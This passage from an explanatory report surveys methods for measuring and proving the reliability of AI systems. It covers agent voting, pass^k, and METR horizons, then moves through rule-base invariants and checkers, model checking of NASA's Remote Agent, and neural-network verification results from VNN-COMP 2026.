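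Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that tasks are independent and that each starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. These assumptions suit a benchmark but exclude long conversations and agents, where a mistake at one step can cause others later. The group says both need a fundamentally different model.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, took a step in that direction by combining HIP-LLM with the older idea of voting. Their agents look up a chemical on a European Union website and report its official hazard statements. Three models read the same page separately, and a voting program keeps each statement that a majority of them report. The system fails if the voting program fails, or if it works but at least two agents are wrong:

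system failure = V + (1 − V) × J

V is the probability that the voting program fails, and J is the probability that at least two agents fail. If V is 5%, the system's failure probability is at least 5%, however many agents it has. Counting any two wrong agents as a system failure is slightly pessimistic, because if two agents omit different statements, each can still be outvoted on the statement it omitted.

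The researchers assumed that 80% of demands would involve chemicals with several hazard statements and that the voting program would fail once in 1,000 demands. The table shows the ranges they obtained for the probability of failure on demand.

| System | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% | 37.7% |
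| Vote, calculated from the three agents | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Vote, from the voted answers themselves | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Voting was more reliable than the worst model but not clearly more reliable than the best one. If the voting program failed on 5% of demands, the calculated range for the vote's failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about as bad as Gemini alone. Users of such a system would do better to identify the best model and use only that one, unless the best model varies by type of task.

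The ranges are much too narrow, as Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only nine chemicals, and submitted each one ten times to each model. Three technical errors left 267 answers, which the calculation treated as independent tests. But Qwen's 30 failures came from three chemicals that it got wrong all ten times, and Gemini's seven came from one, so repeating a chemical added almost no information. When the researchers counted each chemical once, the range widened to 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini, and to 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote. These ranges overlap too much to show whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better.

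The calculated range for the vote also assumed that the agents fail independently. Under that assumption, Gemini and Qwen should both be wrong in about three runs on chemicals with several statements. The vote failed only once in 70 runs, because the two models erred on different chemicals. This was partly luck, since the vote would have failed at least seven times if Gemini's one difficult chemical had been among Qwen's three. Tunctürk and colleagues included a setting for failures with a shared cause, but nine chemicals are too few to estimate its value.

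### Succeeding every time

Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones, but it shows how reliably the agent can repeat a task. Testers measure this with pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds at a task k times in a row, averaged over the tasks.

An average success rate does not determine pass^k. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^8, or 58%. In the extreme case, where the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, pass^8 is 90%.

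The third agent would suit a company that runs the same report every night, because the company can check once whether the agent can do it and then rely on the result. Someone who brings eight different tasks, drawn at random, has a 43% chance of seeing all eight succeed with any of the three agents. For that user, pass^8 would overstate the reliability of the second and third.

The standard way to estimate pass^k from a few runs is to calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs of a task, there are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and only 9 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. This method is correct on average, whereas calculating 0.9^8, which gives 43%, produces estimates that are too high on average. Even with the standard method, ten runs of a single task leave the estimate very uncertain.

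Users need more from an agent than consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups, which cover whether an agent behaves the same way across runs, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its failures are predictable and how much harm they do. The paper found that, on two benchmarks, recent gains in models' abilities had brought only small improvements in reliability.

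METR's time horizons show a similar gap. Few people would delegate work to a model that completes it only half the time, so METR also estimates an 80% horizon. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The model's measured 80% horizon is much shorter, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so a model fails on some short ones and succeeds on some long ones.

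METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap between this model's 50% and 80% horizons is also uncertain. A 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours at a constant failure rate, but only an hour and a half if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon, at which the model still fails one task in five, is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to hand over an afternoon's work.

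## Checking and proving rule bases

Rule bases are a natural place to try mathematical proof on AI software, because people write the rules and others can read them.

### Proof by invariant

A proof about a program usually starts from a precondition, which states what must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it finishes. For a sorting routine, the precondition might be that the routine can compare any two elements of the list, and the postcondition is that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input.

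A program may repeat its steps any number of times, so nobody can follow every possible run from beginning to end. Engineers instead look for an invariant, a statement that is true before the first step and that no step can make false. It is therefore true after any number of steps.

TimSort's rule about its recorded run lengths was meant to be an invariant. The rule holds before any runs are recorded, but the original merging code could break it. The proof of the repaired version shows that engineers can verify important properties of widely used code, but only with great effort.

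Such a proof guarantees the stated property for every input that meets the precondition, provided that the compiler and processor work correctly and the proof contains no mistakes. Rushby says engineers generally use a computer to check fully detailed proofs, because people make slips in so much detail. But the proof languages of his time were so restrictive that engineers had to concentrate on how to say something, and could end up saying the wrong thing. Using a computer could therefore reduce errors in a proof while increasing the risk that it proved something irrelevant.

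### Bagging groceries

Rushby demonstrates the method on a toy expert system for packing shopping, which he takes from a textbook by Patrick Winston. The shop sells six products, each of which counts as large, medium or small. Three of Winston's rules say, in effect:

- Put a large item in a bag that is empty or holds only large items, if the bag is not full.
- Put a medium item in a bag that is empty or holds only medium items, if the bag is not full.
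- Put a small item in any bag that is not full.

A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items. The heaviest large item weighs 4 lb, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 lb each. A bag may break at 30 lb, so the proposed invariant is that every bag weighs less than 30 lb.

The invariant is true at the start, when all the bags are empty. The next step is to take any bag that obeys it and see what each rule can do:

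- The rule for large items applies only if the bag holds at most five of them, which weigh up to 20 lb. One more brings the bag to 24 lb at most.
- The rule for medium items applies only if the bag holds at most 11 of them, which weigh up to 22 lb. One more again brings it to 24 lb at most.
- The rule for small items applies to a bag that holds 14 of them and weighs 28 lb. One more brings it to 30 lb, and the bag may break.

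The rule base is therefore unsafe. Rushby stops at 30 lb, but the third rule would keep adding small items until the bag held 24 of them and weighed as much as 48 lb.

A failed step like this does not always reveal a fault. The proof covers every bag under 30 lb, including bags that the rules might never produce. Here the rules can produce a dangerous one, because a customer can buy 15 jars that weigh 2 lb each. If they could not, the engineers would need a stronger invariant that excludes it.

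Rushby suggests using stronger bags or adding a condition to the third rule. Changing the definition of "full" would also work. Each bag could have 12 places, with a large item taking two and a medium or small item taking one. No item would then weigh more than 2 lb per place, so a full bag would weigh at most 24 lb. All three rules would be safe, but a bag would hold only 12 small items instead of 24, so customers would need more bags.

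Testing every possible order would be a much larger job. A list of r items chosen from six products can take 6^r forms, so there are about 7.8 × 10^77 lists of up to 100 items. Rushby concludes that exhaustive testing is impossible, but his count treats the same items in a different sequence as a new case. If the sequence makes no difference, there are only about 1.7 billion cases, and a computer could run them all. The proof would still cover more than those tests, because it applies to orders of any length.

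A good tester might also have found the fault with one test, since a bag full of the heaviest small items is an obvious boundary case. The proof is more useful for the other two rules, because it shows that they cannot overload a bag, while tests could show only that they had not done so yet.

That conclusion depends on the facts supplied to the proof. The proof assumes that the weights are right and that no other rule puts items into bags, although Winston's full system has more rules. If the shop starts selling a 10 lb turkey and somebody labels it medium, the bags will break even though the reasoning is still valid.

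### When a language model chooses the moves

The bagging proof holds regardless of which rules the engine picks or the order in which it applies them. It would still hold if a language model chose every move, as long as a conventional program carried out only the moves that satisfy a rule's conditions. With the repaired definition of "full", the model could pack badly but could not overload a bag. The guarantee would no longer hold if the model also decided which items count as small, because the weights in the proof would then depend on its judgement.

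The same approach can limit an agent that issues refunds. Engineers could prove that a filter blocks every refund above $100, whatever the agent writes. But the agent could still give one customer fifty refunds of $99. To prevent that, the engineers need an invariant that limits each customer's total, and the filter has to keep a record of past refunds.

Engineers can also make a program check a condition while it runs and stop if the condition is false. Rushby points out that it may then be fairly simple to prove that the program either gives a correct result or stops. Writing good checks is hard, though. In an experiment he cites, 24 students added checks to eight programs with 60 known faults between them. Only nine of the 24 resulting programs detected any faults. The checks revealed six of the known faults and six previously unknown ones, but the students introduced 22 new faults while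 adding the checks.

### Searching rules for signs of a mistake

Even without a property to prove, a program can search code for anomalies, features that suggest a mistake. For example, a programmer who declares a variable but never uses it may have forgotten to handle the situation it was for. Such searches work because conventional programming languages make people state their intentions more than once. Rule languages seldom do, and Rushby observes that almost any collection of syntactically correct rules is a plausible rule base.

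Checkers for rule bases compare the rules with each other. An early one, TEIRESIAS, recorded which pieces of evidence tended to appear together in the rules of the medical system MYCIN. If a doctor added a rule that mentioned two particular findings but not the patient's age, and most other rules with those findings did mention age, TEIRESIAS prompted the doctor to check whether something was missing.

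A later program, CHECK, looked for specific relations between rules. The table illustrates its main checks with rules for a cockpit adviser.

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | "If fuel is low, warn the crew" and "if fuel is low, warn the crew and log the time" |
| Conflict | "If fuel is low, divert" and "if fuel is low, do not divert" |
| Subsumption | "If fuel is low, divert" and "if fuel is low and it is night, divert" |
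| Unnecessary condition | "If fuel is low and it is night, divert" and "if fuel is low and it is not night, divert" |
| Circularity | "If fuel is critical, divert" and "if the advice is to divert, fuel is critical" |
| Missing value | The fuel reading can be normal, low or unknown, but no rule mentions "unknown" |
| Unreachable conclusion | A rule concludes that the runway is icy, but the system never reports this and no other rule uses it |
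| Dead end | A rule needs to know whether the runway is icy, but the system can't ask and no rule concludes it |

An anomaly in a rule base needs a closer look because it may not be an error. A circular set of rules may harmlessly repeat a question until the user gives a valid answer, and a combination of conditions may have no rule because it never occurs. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) reproduces counts from five expert systems in practical use. Of 73 cases of subsumption, 14 were real errors, as were 33 of 75 missing rules and 20 of 24 circularities. A reviewer would have examined 172 warnings to find 67 errors. All 24 circularities came from a single system, so their high error rate may not hold elsewhere.

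### Contradictions spread over several rules

Most of these checks look at two rules at a time, and a contradiction may involve more. Rushby gives an example, shown here without one rule that plays no part in the contradiction:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

No two of these rules conflict by CHECK's definition, because no two have the same conditions. But if Q is true, the first two rules conclude A and B, and the last two then conclude both D and not D.

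A satisfiability test finds the problem. It determines whether any combination of true and false inputs can make a given formula true. The checker first traces each conclusion back to the inputs. The rules conclude D whenever "P or Q" is true, and not D whenever "Q or R" is true. It then tests whether both can be true at once:

(P or Q) and (Q or R)

Setting Q to true satisfies the formula, so the rules can contradict each other. Setting P and R to true also satisfies it, even if Q is false. Five of the eight input combinations lead to a contradiction. If no combination satisfied the formula, the checker would have proved that the rules never conclude both D and not D.

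A similar test finds gaps. In Rushby's example, rules set a variable to "high", "medium" or "false", depending on a condition and a whole number. When the condition is false, the rules choose "high" for numbers above 20, "medium" for numbers from 7 to 20, and "false" for numbers below 6. No rule covers exactly 6. Bellman and Walter needed several pages of algebra to show that the rules were incomplete. Rushby used a theorem prover to try to prove that some rule always applies, and the proof failed. After he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover produced a proof in a couple of seconds.

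The repaired rules give the variable a value in every case, but that value may be wrong. Perhaps the experts wanted "medium" for 6. The theorem prover had no information about what they wanted, so it could not have detected that error.

### What the inference engine does with the rules

These tests treat rules as statements in logic, but an inference engine may not. For example, the rules "if the valve is open, fuel flows" and "if the valve is open and the pump is off, fuel does not flow" are logically consistent because both can be true at once, for instance when the valve is closed. Together they imply that the pump is never off while the valve is open.

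An engine normally applies the rules to the facts it receives, without drawing that conclusion. If it receives the facts that the valve is open and the pump is off, both rules apply, and it may record both that fuel flows and that it doesn't. Using the rules can therefore produce a contradiction even though they are logically consistent. Rushby takes this distinction from the researcher Allen Ginsberg.

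The engine's strategy can also hide the contradiction. If the engine always picks the more specific rule and then stops, it records only that fuel does not flow, which may be what the developers intended. A checker that ignores the strategy would then give a false alarm.

Many engines also assume that a statement is false if they can't deduce that it is true. In Rushby's example, a system that can't deduce that alligators are vegetarians assumes that they are not. This is often convenient, but a cockpit adviser built this way would conclude that a runway is open if it had no report that the runway was closed. In ordinary logic, the question would remain undecided.

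Rushby complained in 1988 that no published check for rule bases formally defined "consistent" and "complete". Rushby and Whitehurst offered a formal definition of consistency the following year. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (1990), Rushby and Crow examined what rules mean in CLIPS, a language for rule-based programs. They used a prototype that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, the thruster backpack astronauts wore to fly outside the Space Shuttle.

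In *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, Waldinger and Stickel (1992) wrote axioms describing how the rule language operates, alongside the rules themselves and facts about the subject. A theorem prover could then try to show that the system always terminates or never reaches a certain state. This addresses the difference between what the rules mean as logic and how the engine runs them, but the proof applies to the real system only if the axioms describe the engine correctly.

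Developers were slow to adopt such methods. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, report that fewer than half the knowledge-based projects they surveyed had any documented requirements. They then helped a NASA team write requirements, along with preconditions and postconditions for each procedure, for a program that monitored the Shuttle's electrical systems. Their work with the team ended before the program was finished, and the team did not seem to keep up the practice as well as the three had hoped.

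### Generating the rules from a model

Rule-base checkers find many problems, which their supporters take as evidence that the checkers work. But Rushby suggests that if such crude tools find so many problems, rule bases may be an unreliable way to represent knowledge, and deeper problems may remain. As evidence, he cites a comparison of two systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical power supply.

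Engineers wrote the first system by hand. A checking program found seven problems in its 110 rules, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 faults on a satellite simulator. In *The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models*, Pearce (1988) built the second system automatically from a qualitative model, which describes how components affect each other in terms such as "high" and "low" instead of exact numbers. A program made each component in the model fail in turn and recorded the symptoms. A learning algorithm then turned these examples into rules.

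The second system had 75 rules and diagnosed all 14 faults. The checker found no problems in it, and according to Rushby it took half as long to develop.

Fourteen faults are too few to show how much better the second system was. If both systems faced the same 14, they differed on only four, and the second was right each time. If two equally good systems differed on four faults, one or the other would be right on all four one time in eight. A perfect score on 14 randomly chosen faults would also be compatible with an error rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. And since the comparison included only one hand-written system, that system may have done worse because of who wrote it.

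The way the rules were generated is a better reason to prefer them. Pearce reports that they are complete and consistent with respect to the model and diagnose its component failures with 100% accuracy. Engineers still have to check that the model behaves like the satellite, but this is easier than examining 75 separate rules because the model describes the components and their connections. Rushby compares the generated rules to compiled machine code, which programmers seldom read because they work on the source code.

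The 14 tests therefore checked mainly whether the model agreed with the simulator. If both left out the same type of failure, the tests could not reveal the omission. The program also learned from one failure at a time, so the rules are not guaranteed to give the right diagnosis when two components fail together.

### Remote Agent before its flight

NASA's Remote Agent was an AI system that controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 for part of May 1999. It had a planner that worked out what the probe should do, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnostic component called Livingstone that monitored the probe for failures. The executive ran many tasks at once, which created a risk of errors that depend on exactly when one task interrupts another.

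Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and testers have little control over which order occurs. A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. If it finds a state or sequence of states that breaks a stated property, it prints the steps that led there.

In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive in 1997. Tasks in this part locked the conditions they needed, such as a camera being on, so that no other task could change them. The researchers checked whether a task always releases all its locks before it ends, and whether every task that depends on a locked condition stops if that condition fails.

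They found five errors. One violated the first property and three violated the second, all because tasks interrupted each other at unexpected moments. The fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

The researchers spent most of their effort on the model, taking about 12 person-weeks to reduce some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. SPIN then took at most about 20 seconds for each check. Every error in the model was also an error in the program, but the researchers had simplified the code informally, so they could not rule out having removed other errors.

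### The failure in flight

Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not carried out a command. Its executive was stuck, but the rest of the probe was healthy.

One of its tasks repeatedly checked a counter to see whether a new event had occurred. If none had, the task went to sleep until the next event. On this occasion, an event arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, so the task missed it. This left two tasks in a deadlock, each waiting for a signal from the other.

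One of the five errors from 1997 had the same form, in another part of the executive. Havelund and colleagues had suggested fixing it by making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt. But they were evaluating the method, not approving the software for flight, and they lacked the resources to check all of it. The developers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended.

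The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of ground testing, because the necessary timing never occurred. Even under ideal conditions, 300 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that failures occur less than once in 100 hours on average. A system that fails once in 100 hours on average has an 18% chance of failing in its first 20. The conditions were not ideal, since small changes in the computer or its other tasks can alter the timing.

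After the failure, the researchers challenged themselves to find the error over a weekend without help from the flight team. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled them, and by Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. However, the researchers had heard that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. This makes the result less impressive as a test of the tool, but it does show that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion.

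The flight team had meanwhile found the error from the probe's data. They wrote a fix but decided not to send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur. They ran a new six-hour exercise instead, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

### Checking plans and diagnostic models

The deadlock was a familiar kind of fault that could have occurred in any program that runs several tasks at once. Other researchers looked at the parts of Remote Agent that handled planning and diagnosis.

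The planner worked from constraints that engineers had written down, such as which activities may not overlap. Menzies and Pecheur describe how Martin Feather and Ben Smith used these constraints to build an oracle. Their program loaded each finished plan into a database and turned each constraint into a query that searched for violations, so they could check any number of plans automatically. Checking plans this way is much easier than proving that the planner never produces a bad one, but it covers only the plans that the planner has produced. It also can't find a mistake in a constraint, because the planner and the oracle use the same constraints.

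Livingstone reasoned from a model of the equipment it monitored, which listed how each component could work or fail. Pecheur and Reid Simmons wrote a translator that converts such models into the language of a model checker called SMV. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making rocket fuel from the atmosphere of Mars. That model had about 10^50 states, but SMV could process it in less than a minute because it represents large groups of states by formulas instead of visiting each state. The model also suited this method because every state was within three steps of the start.

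Engineers can use this translator to check whether a model contains contradictions and whether diagnosis is possible. Suppose a valve sticks in one sequence of events and a sensor breaks in another, but every reading is the same in both. No diagnostic system could tell the two apart. To look for such cases, the engineers run two copies of the model side by side and search for a pair of sequences with identical readings but different failures. If they find one, they need another sensor rather than different diagnostic software.

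## Proving properties of neural networks

Once trained, a neural network is a fixed formula built from many small calculating units. It has no readable rules, but mathematicians can prove properties of the formula even when nobody understands why the network gives the answers it does.

### What these proofs state

Most of these proofs show that for every input in a stated region, the output stays in a stated set. The standard case is local robustness, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines around a single example. In a common version, the network is locally robust at an image whose correct class is known if it gives that class to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a small number ε.

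Testing can't cover such a region. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may go up or down by one brightness level or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

A verifier is a program that looks for these proofs by searching for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If it finds one, the property is false, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

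### A network with two units

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two such units:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The quickest way to bound y is to work out a range for each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, or −1 and 2.

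That range is correct but too wide. For y to equal −1, the first unit would need x = 0 and the second x = 2. The interval method loses the information that both units receive the same x.

Splitting the inputs at x = 1 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so y = x. When x is between 1 and 2, the units return x and x − 1, so y = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1.

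In a larger network, every unit can double the number of cases, because its input may or may not be positive. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Some units don't need to be split into cases. Here, the first unit's input is never negative, so only the second has two cases. A smaller input region usually leaves fewer units to split, which makes the proof easier.

Verifying such networks is nonetheless NP-complete, as *Reluplex* showed in 2017. No known method is fast on every NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

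### Avoiding most of the cases

Apart from its ReLU functions, a network of this kind consists of linear equations, which computers solve easily. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a constraint solver that takes advantage of this. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that the solver works on the linear part first and handles the ReLU functions only when necessary.

To find out whether y can reach 1.5 in the small network, the solver might first propose x = 2, with outputs of 2 and 0 from the two units. These values satisfy the equation for y, but the second unit should output 1. The solver tries to repair the mismatch, and splits that unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. In a large network, it can often ignore many of the units.

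Bound propagation works forwards or backwards through a network's layers to calculate limits on each layer's output. The interval method is its simplest form. CROWN, a more accurate form, encloses each ReLU function between two straight lines, which preserves the bounds' dependence on the input x.

In the example, the first unit is simply x. The second is never above x/2 and never below s(x − 1), for any slope s from 0 to 1. These lines imply that

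x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − s(x − 1)

The left side is never below 0. With s = 0, the right side can reach 2, but with s = 1 it is always 1. A verifier that adjusts the slope therefore proves the exact range, 0 to 1, without splitting.

Straight-line bounds are usually somewhat loose in larger networks, and interval bounds are much looser. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the lines inside a network with intervals, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. Loose bounds don't lead to a false proof, but they may leave the verifier unable to decide whether a property holds.

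Branch-and-bound deals with the undecided cases. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they are inconclusive, it splits the region or one of the units and calculates tighter bounds for each part. It discards every part for which the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. Graphics processors can handle thousands of parts at once. With unlimited time this method settles the question, but in practice the time often runs out.

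### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known test of these methods is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. One required property is that the network does not give "clear of conflict" the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

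*Reluplex* could verify networks about ten times as large as earlier methods, but the original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The standard ACAS Xu set now contains 186 problems: four properties to check on all 45 networks, and six more to check on one network each. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

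ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are a few physical quantities. Engineers can define a dangerous situation as ranges of distance, angle and speed, without needing example images or people to label them.

Some properties of small controllers cover every state within fixed limits. In one set of 12 problems, the verifier must determine whether a controlled system that starts in a safe state is still safe at the next step. This property is an invariant, like the weight limit on the grocery bags. Three verifiers solved all 12 problems, proving six properties and refuting six.

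### The 2026 competition

These results come from an annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

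The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | about 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
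| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | not listed | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has a perfect score, while the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller, do not. Some of the problems for the large network allow only one pixel to change, so most of its units probably do not need to be split.

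The people who propose problems choose them partly to suit the competition and often remove the easiest ones, so the 94% doesn't measure the share of useful properties that engineers could prove about their own networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One classifier for small photographs labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier can also prove that changes of up to two brightness levels out of 255 won't alter the label. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, is right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), theorists have shown that networks suited to simple interval proofs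 exist, but the known way of constructing them probably requires exponentially many units.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is software, so it can have faults. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Agate's developer reports a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

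These figures combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs, so they don't show how many proofs were false. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They usually can't check a proof this way, and detect a false one only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

A verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. This result is hard to interpret because the people who prepared that set had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "proved" could have got the same result. ACT may use a better method, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

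Two of the sets test the verifiers themselves. One consists of networks built from logical formulas with known answers, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The winner's only incorrect answer was on the second set. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Randomised smoothing

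Developers can get a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large to verify. In randomised smoothing, they add random noise to many copies of an input, run the network on each, and return the most common answer. If one answer is common enough, a small change to the input can't change which answer is most common.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. That answer stays the most common for every input within a distance

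R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Developers estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies of a scan all receive the label "malignant", they can claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.997. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.25 × 2.75, or 0.69. An attacker limited to this R could change one pixel value by 0.69, or all 3,072 values of a small colour image by about 0.012 each. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, R would rise only to 1.00.

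The method works for a network of any size because it only requires running the network. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run, so each answer in service also takes many runs. Adding more noise lets the guarantee cover a larger distance but makes the images harder to classify. Unlike a mathematical proof, the guarantee can also be wrong if the random samples are unrepresentative.

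### What researchers have proved about transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that calculate how much weight to give the other words when processing each word. To do this, they multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, which makes accurate bounds harder to calculate than for ReLU networks. Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that verifying a network with one layer of 262,144 units took nearly 27 gigabytes on a single graphics processor. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed.

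In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report verifying GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, from input to output. They believe nobody had done this before at that size. On a version with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so many true properties may have remained unproved.

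Their regions are extremely small. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and the researchers allowed these numbers to change slightly. The changes they consider typical are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. Such a region contains no other sentence that a user could type, so the result does not show how the model responds to a rewording.

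The certificates that cover several layers also depend on an estimate. The method approximates the network by a simpler formula, samples the error of the approximation and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A proof that uses this estimate is valid only if the estimate is at least as large as the true error. The group found no counterexample in 450 checks and describes a fallback that doesn't rely on sampling but gives looser bounds.

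Verifying one block of a transformer at a time makes the problem smaller. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for models that include Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters. It tests how closely a simplified replacement matches part of the original model, and the median check took about 1.4 minutes. Guarantees about separate blocks don't automatically combine into a guarantee about the model's answers, because small deviations in one block can grow in the next.

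*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies how a model of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks. The proof covers a circuit that the researchers constructed, not the one GPT-2 had learned. It holds only for a declared set of prompts, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set.

By 2026, researchers had proved narrow properties of small or old language models, in tiny regions or for restricted tasks. None of these results comes close to proving that a chat assistant will answer a whole class of requests correctly.

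### Provably stable and still wrong

Faster computers would help with scale but would not supply a specification. Suppose the tumour classifier labels a malignant scan as healthy, and a verifier proves that no change of up to two brightness levels alters the label. The proof is correct even though the label is wrong. Researchers can rule out this case for a test image because they know the right label, but for a new patient's scan they can prove only that the label is stable.

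Robustness is the wrong requirement if ε is large enough to erase a small tumour from the scan, because the correct label should then change. A developer has to choose a region in which every image should get the same label, which for medical scans requires a specialist's judgement.

For language, researchers must first decide what the region should represent. One of the competition's text classifiers separates medical questions by risk, and another recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. To define the regions for these classifiers, the researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They took the smallest box containing those lists and asked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside it.

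The winner proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also assumes the labels are correct, and it covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

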